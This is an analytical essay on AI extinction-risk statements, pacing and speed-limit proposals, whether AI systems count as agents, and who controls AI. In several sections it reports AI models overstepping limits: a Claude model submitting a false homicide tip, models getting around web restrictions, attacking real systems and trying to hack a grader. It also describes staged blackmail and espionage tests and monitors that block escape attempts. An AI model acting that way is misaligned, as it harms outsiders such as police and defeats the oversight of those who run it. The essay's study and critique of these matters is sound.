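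The press release is better evidence for Lazar and colleagues' objection. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, lists malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, then separately raises the risk that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence". This is the picture they objected to, in which people misuse AI now and AI itself threatens humanity later.

Their objection to what the statement omits is stronger than their objection to what the phrase implies. Suppose the sentence had read, "Mitigating the risk that AI companies will cause human extinction should be a global priority." It would have covered most of the same scenarios, since companies build the systems in nearly all of them, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could hardly have signed it without accusing themselves. The actual wording let them warn about a danger without mentioning their part in it. It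 doesn't show whether they wanted it that way, for publicity or to shape regulation.

Lazar and colleagues also argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centers at once. If they believed the danger was further off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee, harms that were already happening should come first. The second argument overlooks that people can prepare for a distant danger while they deal with a present one, and that some preparations take years. The first argument became stronger three years later, when one of those company heads wrote that the danger was close but kept his data centers running.

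The statement did not rule out very different policies, as a speech by the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, soon showed. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on September 13, von der Leyen (2023) read it out in full to the European Parliament as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then asked for quick adoption of the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement existed. She also proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modeled on the one for climate change, and announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. The panel could have helped with extinction risk. The supercomputer plan was industrial policy, and if it had any effect on the risk, it was to add more developers.

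### A prohibition with conditions

The Future of Life Institute issued another call, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It is nearly as short as the one-sentence 2023 statement, but it proposes a policy of prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The preamble assigns responsibility by describing superintelligence as the stated goal of many leading AI companies. Extinction comes last in its list of concerns, after lost jobs, lost freedoms and threats to national security.

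The second condition is close to a question Lazar and colleagues raised in 2023, which was whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such systems at all. The signatories were also a more political group. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, alongside Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates. None of the people Hardin names runs a leading AI company. More than 71,000 people eventually signed.

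The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the statement, and its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent of them "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result. Five percent supported current unregulated development, and Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent of the race. The more relevant figure is the 64 percent who thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe.

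Stuart Russell, who signed all three documents, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition could end. But it would be hard to enforce because no company has a separate superintelligence project that an inspector could close, a problem that neither he nor the statement addresses. A company trains a better model, uses it to help with research and trains another. A law would have to specify which of these steps is forbidden, and to whom.

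### Amodei's two essays

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were discussing those steps. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who both co-authored the GovAI paper on an intelligence explosion. The signatories say that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace of AI development, which left the companies free to carry on in the meantime. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

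*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, went further and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

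He describes the swarm as behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective", which is about the strongest form of agent framing. His remedies, however, are all duties for organizations. The first is that every leading company should give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic immediately committed to this. The second is that companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. The third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it can be verified.

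Amodei also argued that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it doesn't apply to the rest of the pause letter, because a government can set up a regulator, write liability rules and train auditors while the models are still weak. Some of what he now wants would be further along if governments had started in 2023.

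At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, calls for binding rules. He writes that the danger from AI depends largely on its builders and the societies that regulate them, a view consistent with what Lazar and colleagues argued in 2023. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block a model's release,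 training or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, so that states can go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as adding that compliance should not protect a company from being sued.

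| Call | Who should act | What they should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | AI labs, or governments if labs refuse | Pause for six months, then accept audits, regulators and liability |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Not stated | Treat extinction risk as a global priority |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Not stated, but the call is for a prohibition | Forbid superintelligence until scientists and the public agree |
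| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The U.S. government | Support work on tools for slowing down |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI companies, then governments | Admit embedded evaluators and coordinate the pace |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Lawmakers and AI companies | Require assessments, tests and waiting periods |

From May 2023 onward, the calls moved from warning of a danger to listing duties, but the earlier pause letter had already listed most of those duties. The new development by late 2026 was that the head of a leading company was proposing legal limits on his own industry, some of them with specific numbers.

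### Fourteen days

Under the proposed law, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes this shorter wait to competition and to investors, who had only been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market since earlier that month. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

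Somewhat like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, a waiting period makes each round of self-improvement take longer without changing the gain from it, so it can slow an intelligence explosion but cannot prevent one. A 14-day wait would limit a company to at most 26 rounds a year in which each new model helps build the next, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to between four and six. Training a new generation can still take months, so a 14-day wait hardly restricts anyone today, though it would matter a great deal if rounds shrank to days.

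Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with a model of AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14 days throughout the takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

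Amodei called the six-week postponement of training "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland calculates that it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during the postponement, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both men can be right, because a company can give up much of its commercial lead without slowing the technology much.

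Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who had signed the pause letter, was much angrier. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate us from the point of no return. Waiting 14 days for each would gain humanity 84 days, less than three months. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h who offers to slow down to 50. After the second essay, he revised the offered speed to 85.

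His calculation favors Anthropic in one respect, as he points out, because it assumes that nothing useful happens during the waits. The same calculation for waits of 60 to 90 days gives a delay of a year to a year and a half, several times what Lifland's model gives. The two estimates use slightly different endpoints, but much of the difference probably comes from research that continues with the older AI model. A waiting period would have to be much longer than 90 days to cause a year's delay, unless the research were restricted as well. Lifland favors limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

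Häggström objects even more to Anthropic's condition that it will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors have to do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argues that a careful company at the front can pull the others toward better practices, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz responds to that admission by arguing that if Anthropic's example makes rivals copy its safety practices, its progress also makes them race, and that the practices are still far from good enough.

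Lifland also worries about China, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Amodei is right, 60 to 90 days per model is a sensible opening proposal, although 14 days is still very little. Both periods would be far too short if Lifland is right.

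## Whether AI is a separate agent

Amodei's essays describe AI as an actor but propose duties for companies and governments. Some critics would say that the description undermines the proposal, because it makes a machine the culprit. Whether it does depends on what "agent" means. To call an AI system an agent can be to make any of four claims:

1. It selects actions toward a goal.
2. It acts without step-by-step instruction.
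3. It has interests of its own, so things can go well or badly for it.
4. It bears responsibility for what it does.

Familiar examples show that these claims don't have to be true together.

| | Selects actions toward a goal | Acts without step-by-step instruction | Has interests of its own | Bears responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Guard dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
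| Company | Yes | Yes | Only those of the people in it | Yes, in law |
| Adult employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A robot vacuum cleaner can clean a floor unsupervised, choosing its own path. But a dirty carpet isn't bad for it, and if it breaks a vase, only its owner and its maker can sensibly be blamed. Responsibility doesn't require feelings, however. A company has none, but a court can hold it liable because the law lets it own money, sign contracts and answer lawsuits.

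Researchers can test the first two claims by blocking a system's usual route to a result and seeing whether it finds another, or by leaving it to work alone for an hour and seeing how far it gets. There is no accepted test for whether a system has interests, and no experiment could show that a machine is responsible, because courts and lawmakers assign responsibility.

The phrase "goals of its own" can mean goals that nobody intended, or goals that a machine has because it cares what happens to it. The agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomato plants had a goal of its own only in the first sense, since the bucket made it no better off. The argument for extinction requires only goals of the first kind and enough autonomy to act on them.

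### The charge of anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to things that lack them. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, criticizes the idea of AGI as anthropomorphic. Its subtitle is "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The review by Bareis and colleagues found human-like conceptions of AI throughout the academic literature on existential risk.

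Clever people usually also have ambition, pride and a fear of death, because evolution produced all of these in the same animal. Someone who sees cleverness in a machine may wrongly assume that it has the other traits too. Pointing out this mistake is a good objection to anyone who expects a superintelligence to resent its makers. It is a weaker objection to instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI would protect itself in order to finish its task, even if it felt no fear.

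The field's vocabulary makes it easier to mistake AI for a separate agent. LaCroix and colleagues coined the term "glosslighting" for using human words to name narrow technical functions. A language model's "attention", for instance, is a set of numerical weights on pieces of text. Researchers who use such words benefit from the everyday associations and can still deny they meant them.

Other critics accept that an AI system might have goals but deny that it could be independent. Richards, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at McGill University, made this case with Agüera y Arcas and other colleagues in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a reply to the 2023 extinction statement. They write that one species can drive another to extinction by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing the environment, and they find that none of these applies to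 current AI. Like Pinker, they see AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity as a safeguard, and they compare it to people's dependence on the plants that produce oxygen.

That argument is about power. Something can depend on people and still harm them, as a dog can bite the owner who feeds it. The claim that AI doesn't compete with people for resources has also become less convincing, since data centers now strain local electrical grids and water supplies. But it is companies that bid for the electricity, which supports the critics' broader point about who is acting.

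An AI system can also serve someone else's agenda. Finke and Casper (2026) found in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them more than they do other controversies. They quote OpenAI's rule that its assistant must never steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Someone who watched only for the machine's own agenda might overlook one that favors its maker. They also quote DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as saying that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks come from how people apply it, but a system that favors its maker isn't neutral even before anyone applies it.

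### Protest against "AI"

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, go further than the charge of anthropomorphism. They argue that even people who oppose AI strengthen the companies behind it if they treat "AI" as one actor. Their title comes from graffiti on a building in Montréal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "AI" does not refer to one thing. It covers methods, individual models, apps, data centers and machines that don't exist, such as a superintelligence.
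2. People who protest against "AI" as such treat all of this as a single thing with a will of its own.
3. Companies benefit from the same picture, because a product that could destroy civilization must be powerful and therefore valuable.
4. So the protest makes the companies' claims more believable, and the people who made the decisions drop out of view.

Luccioni and LaCroix compare the panic about AI to a moral panic. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, authorities and newspapers stir up alarm about a disliked group. They think the panic about AI is the reverse, since company heads raise the alarm about their own products.

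Their best example concerns the climate. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in a 2026 interview that the world would be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The AI methods that help most with climate research are mainly small predictive programs. The new data centers mostly serve large language models, which use orders of magnitude more energy and have offered little proven help. Because both are called AI, the benefits of the small programs seem to justify data centers that those programs don't require.

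That example shows how a company can profit when people treat AI as one *thing*, but not that protesters help companies by treating AI as one *actor*, which is the more surprising claim. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure whether any protest has raised a company's value or influence. Some facts in it suggest the opposite. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted data center construction amid public opposition, which doesn't strengthen the companies that want to build there. Luccioni and LaCroix could answer that those campaigns worked because they targeted particular buildings with known demands for power and water. That would be a good answer, but it would reduce their claim to the much milder one that vague protest achieves less than specific protest.

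Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that if "AI" does not name a unified class of technologies, policies to govern it will necessarily fail. This is too strong, since governments regulate food even though soup and chewing gum have little in common. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted watermarks after the EU's AI Act required providers to mark AI-generated content. They are right that a bad definition can do serious damage. Canada's proposed AI law would have governed "high impact systems" but left the definition to later regulations, and it never passed.

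Even if "AI" is not an agent, a particular AI system may be one, just as an individual animal can be an agent although "animals" is not the name of one. Luccioni and LaCroix write that, in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, AI agents "accessed the Internet in order to examine datasets". By writing "in order to", they attribute a goal to the agents, and it is hard to describe what happened without doing so.

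### The owner of the guard dog

Their more serious complaint about the Hugging Face incident is that talk of a rogue agent excused OpenAI. In their view, it presented the company's security failures as unpredictable quirks of behavior, when ordinary rules on cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility should have applied.

According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), Air Canada tried to avoid liability by claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own behavior. The claim failed, and in 2024 the airline had to pay a customer the chatbot had misled. A German court has since held chatbot operators liable for what their chatbots make up. Luccioni and LaCroix cite both cases but regard such rulings as isolated.

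Air Canada wrongly inferred that its chatbot was responsible for its answer because it acted autonomously. No employee had dictated the answer, but the chatbot could not take responsibility for compensating the customer because it had no money to pay them.

If an AI system selects its own actions, its maker and its user have more to guard against, so their duties should grow rather than shrink. A guard dog is a similar case. Its owner buys it so that it will act while he is asleep. If it bites a visitor, in many places he has to pay, although he never gave the order. He is liable because the dog can act by itself, and he needs a fence for the same reason.

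The law on dogs favors the critics in one way, though. Some American states still follow an old rule under which an owner may escape liability for a dog's first bite if nothing had suggested that the dog was dangerous. A company that calls its system's behavior an unforeseeable quirk is making the same defense. But that defense works only if nobody could have predicted the behavior, and a good description of a system's goals makes its behavior easier to predict. A company that has announced that its models tend to get around restrictions can hardly claim that the next case was unforeseeable.

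Such descriptions also help engineers restrain a system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to probe or escape its test environment. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The engineers who built it had to think about what a model might attempt, because a list of known software faults would miss any unforeseen route.

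### Claude on real websites

The events Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 are a fair test for both sides. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, the company's AI model: exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on its own web access. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

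The best-known case began on July 18. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

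The tip did little damage. It was marked as spam and never reached the police, who later found it in the site's records. But Mitchell (2026) points out in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. The company told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip.

Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police were angry. Their statement mentioned grieving families and called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met with Anthropic representatives. The company said it was changing Claude's training, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern,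 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

The first two claims about agency are true of Claude here. It invented a task that suited the page and carried it out, and nobody had told it to pose as a witness. There is no sign that it had an interest in the result. Claude had no memory behind "I recall seeing someone", which is probably just the sort of thing people write on such forms. Readers would be anthropomorphizing if they took the sentence literally or concluded that Claude was hostile to the Philadelphia police.

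Nobody seems to have been confused about who was responsible either. Most headlines made the AI model the subject of the sentence, as agent framing does, but they also named Anthropic, and the police took their complaint to the company. This is only one case, and it was an easy one because Anthropic had come forward on its own; the critics' worry is more plausible when a company denies everything.

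### What each description hides

Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Describing the behavior by its goal is useful because it connects four kinds of action that would otherwise look like unrelated faults, which engineers could repair one at a time. Engineers can then expect other kinds of workaround wherever a restriction prevents Claude from finishing a task.

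In this case, Anthropic's decisions explain the false tip better than Claude's persistence does. According to the published account, no restriction stood in Claude's way, and it was doing roughly what its assignment asked. Anyone who lets software make up tasks for random live pages should expect it to reach a sensitive form sooner or later. Anthropic chose live pages when it could have used copies. It let the model submit forms, apparently without a person checking each one, and its monitoring missed the tip for more than two months. Reporting only that "Claude submitted a false tip" leaves out these decisions.

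The test's setup does not fully explain what Claude did. A temporary worker with the same instructions would have known better than to invent a sighting in a murder case. If Anthropic had used copies of the web pages, the police would never have received the tip, but Claude's judgment would have been just as poor, and customers use Claude on real websites. The other cases in the report happened in different settings, some during ordinary work inside the company, so changing this test would not have prevented them.

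More serious incidents earlier in the year show how much an institutional account can hide. During security tests, several Claude models attacked real computer systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts the cause in the setup. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration the connection was real. The same outside partner had built all the tests in question. In July Anthropic gave a similar explanation, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. It blamed the "harness" and the way staff had run the tests more than the model's alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.)

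In September Anthropic changed its mind. It now thought Claude had been reckless and had read the evidence selectively, in favor of believing the internet was simulated. Anthropic tested this by editing a record of one incident so that a simulation looked less likely. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it recognized that real harm had become more likely. If a false belief had been the only cause of the attacks, weakening that belief should have stopped them.

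This case counts against the view that agent language protects companies. The company first blamed the test setup and only later the model. For a company that sells models, a badly configured test is less embarrassing to admit than a problem with the model.

The September assessment also shows that a description of a model's goals has to be precise. Anthropic says the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, except in some cases when they tried to stop the task. It also says they did not coordinate with other agents or hide evidence of their actions. Nearly all of this behavior fits a goal of finishing the exercise rather than escaping, because a model that wanted to escape would have used its unexpected internet access for something other than the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own product, although it released one of the transcripts for others to analyze.

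In a follow-up letter, Representative Casar's office described AI both as a separate agent and as a tool. The office asked how an Anthropic model tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding, which someone who thought of AI only as a tool might not have asked. It also asked when Anthropic's staff have to report an incident to the company's leadership, the people affected and the government. Someone concerned only with rogue machines might have left out that question.

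### Agent language in 2026

Evidence that AI models have motives beyond their task comes mainly from staged tests. Researchers at Anthropic call it "agentic misalignment" when a model "pursues its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Earlier tests included blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail.

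These tests show that a model can act on an aim its user did not give it, but not that success matters to the model. Language models learn from human writing, in which people protect their friends and threaten their enemies, so a model could reproduce the pattern without caring about anyone. Whether the model cares makes no difference to the person being blackmailed, but it determines whether AI systems have interests, which these tests leave open.

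| Description | Is it accurate for the systems of 2026? |
| --- | --- |
| "Claude submitted a false tip" | Yes, though it leaves out who set the task |
| "Claude tends to get around restrictions in order to finish a task" | Yes, and it helps to predict the next case |
| "The model pursued an aim that its user had not given it" | Yes, in some staged tests |
| "Claude wanted to deceive the police" | No, nothing suggests that it cared about the result |
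| "AI is breaking free" | No, "AI" is not one actor, and the models in the security tests kept to their exercises |
| "The AI did it, so the company is not to blame" | No, the company trained the model, set the task and gave it access |

Even the name "Claude" can be too broad, because it covers different models, each with many copies running at the same time. Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip, Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website, and Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software. A claim about what "Claude" wants may be true of only some of them, so an accurate description has to name the model and the task.

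AI systems that select their own actions are therefore agents, but not separate ones. Lawmakers could make them legally separate by giving them the status of a company, but that would be a poor idea while the systems own nothing. A developer could assign each risky system to a legal entity with no money, and the next customer misled by a chatbot would have nobody to collect damages from.

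## The people and institutions that control AI

Even an AI system that selects its own actions runs on somebody's computers, and people decide what it can access. The institutional account explains the dangers of AI by who makes such decisions, what they stand to gain and who can overrule them. If this account is right, the same model can be safe in one organization and dangerous in another.

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares how rival groups imagine AI's future, finds a version of this view at DAIR, the research institute founded by computer scientist Timnit Gebru. DAIR holds that what a technology does to people depends on who uses it and how. It also holds that no technology is politically neutral, and that deciding not to build something is a valid and sometimes necessary choice.

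### Who decides, and who can overrule them

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Who could overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to train, and how soon | The heads of AI companies, with their investors' money | Company boards and lawmakers |
| Who gets chips and electricity | Chip makers and the owners of data centers | Governments, through export controls and building permits |
| Which safeguards a product has | The company that sells it | Regulators, and courts after something goes wrong |
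| Where to rely on it | Hospitals, banks, armies and public agencies | The regulators of each sector |
| What it may do without asking | The staff who set it up | Their managers, or an operator with a working off switch |

Few people in this chain can see all of it. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Patients had no say in Epic's choice of that input or in the hospitals' decision to rely on the tool.

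The example comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It is the fullest statement of the institutional account, although they don't use that name. They also use self-driving cars to show the effect of incentives. Waymo had a cautious safety culture and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused much of Waymo's success. So few companies can't establish this, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company, but the threat of losing a license clearly mattered to Cruise.

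Harm from social media is harder to attribute than harm from a car crash. Researchers can argue for years about whether a recommendation algorithm made a teenager miserable. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on such algorithms, and regulators were slow to act.

The account therefore predicts the most trouble where harm is hard to trace, where it falls on outsiders and where nobody can revoke a license. By this standard, AI research inside the leading companies is prone to trouble. Outsiders see little of it, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed, and a company needs no license to use a new model on its own research.

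### What 81 papers leave out

Bareis and colleagues examined whether the academic literature on existential risk takes any of this into account. On September 27, 2024, they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI, or AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction. They found 159 papers in Scopus and 74 in Web of Science. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110. On closer reading, they dropped another 29 that were not in English or not mainly about existential risk. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81.

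They put three questions to the papers:

1. How do they define AI and risk, and how do they connect the two?
2. How do they treat time, probability and plausibility?
3. Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss?

Many papers defined AI by comparing it with people, often using its results in games and benchmarks. A considerable share referred to consciousness or sentience, mostly without explaining how a machine would acquire it. According to one, AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality".

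Many answers to the second question included calculations. One paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another estimated that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures make the people who produce them look like experts on a future that nobody can calculate.

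The review's answer to the third question matters most for the institutional account. Almost none of the papers discussed background conditions, such as who owns the data centers, where the chips and money come from, or what governments are doing. The papers portrayed AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply kept rising. The review names three exceptions. Singler studied the stories people tell about an AI apocalypse. Thorstad wrote about the limits of chips and other resources. Leggett compared AI beyond human control to a corporate market that already manipulates people and whose only goal is a return on capital.

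This omission matters most in the parts of the extinction argument that concern speed and intervention. A forecast that AI will pass human ability by a certain year depends on chips, electricity and investment, and an argument that people will fail to stop a dangerous system depends on who those people are and what they would lose by stopping it. An argument that an agent with a goal has reason to avoid being switched off doesn't need to mention who owns the system.

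The review searched only for papers that use the vocabulary of existential risk. It could therefore miss work by an economist who studies the chip market or a lawyer who writes about suing AI companies, since they may never mention human extinction. The review is good evidence that peer-reviewed papers on existential risk neglect institutions, but this finding can't be extended to scholars of AI in general. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical voices seem to publish outside these two databases.

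Much of the other side also publishes outside peer-reviewed journals. The review leaves out blogs, books and commentaries, which it notes dominate the debate, in the hope that peer-reviewed papers would be more rigorous. This excludes Bostrom's 2014 book and Carlsmith's report, one of whose six premises is about the incentives to build AI agents. It also excludes scenarios like *AI 2027*, which appeared after the search. That scenario may be implausible, but its most important actors are AI companies, the government and the military.

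The search was also more than two years old by December 2026. It predates METR's assessment, the GovAI paper on automated research and Amodei's essays, all of which discuss what particular companies are doing. The review describes its findings in phrases such as "almost no contribution", without counts, so a later review could not easily measure whether the literature has improved.

The review also fails to distinguish some of the people who want to speed AI up from those who want to slow it down, a distinction that any account of power over AI needs. It says that the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move the existential-risk agenda to the center of U.S. policy. But Andreessen is one of that agenda's best-known opponents. According to *The Stories We Govern By*, he calls technology "the glory of human ambition" and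 the only sustainable source of growth.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor supply much of what those papers lack. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything over several decades while people stayed in charge of them. The word has annoyed even some readers who take the idea seriously. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a technology that could automate most of what workers do would be highly abnormal.

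Their essay divides technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. In diffusion, people slowly adopt the products and then change their habits, companies and laws to suit them. Each stage can only move so fast, so even a sudden improvement in methods would take a long time to transform the economy.

The last stage can be slow, as it was with electric motors. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. AI has shown a similar gap between ability and use. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. In August 2024,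 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gave radiology as another example. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss control in terms of power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. In their view, people who fear superintelligence fear that AI's growing capabilities will bring it power, and that its power will end human control. These people usually assume that nobody can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would let capabilities grow and keep the power with people.

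They would do this with methods engineers already use elsewhere. A system can have access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker can stop it when it crosses a threshold, monitors can alert a person when it behaves oddly, and designers can make its actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving them without checking. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as factory work came to consist of supervising machines.

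"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. It gives the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that it does less damage. They would stop AI-written phishing emails with spam filters and browser warnings rather than by making models refuse to write persuasive emails, since a model can't tell whether such an email is for marketing or fraud. They oppose nonproliferation, their word for keeping powerful AI in few hands, because it would be hard to enforce and because one leak or flaw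 would affect everyone if everyone relied on a few models.

### The replies

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander helped to write, disputes six of the essay's theses. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, while the boldest set the pace of adoption. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital committee deciding that they should. The AI Futures Project is most concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armies. An AI company can use its newest model for research the day it is ready, without having to redesign a factory.

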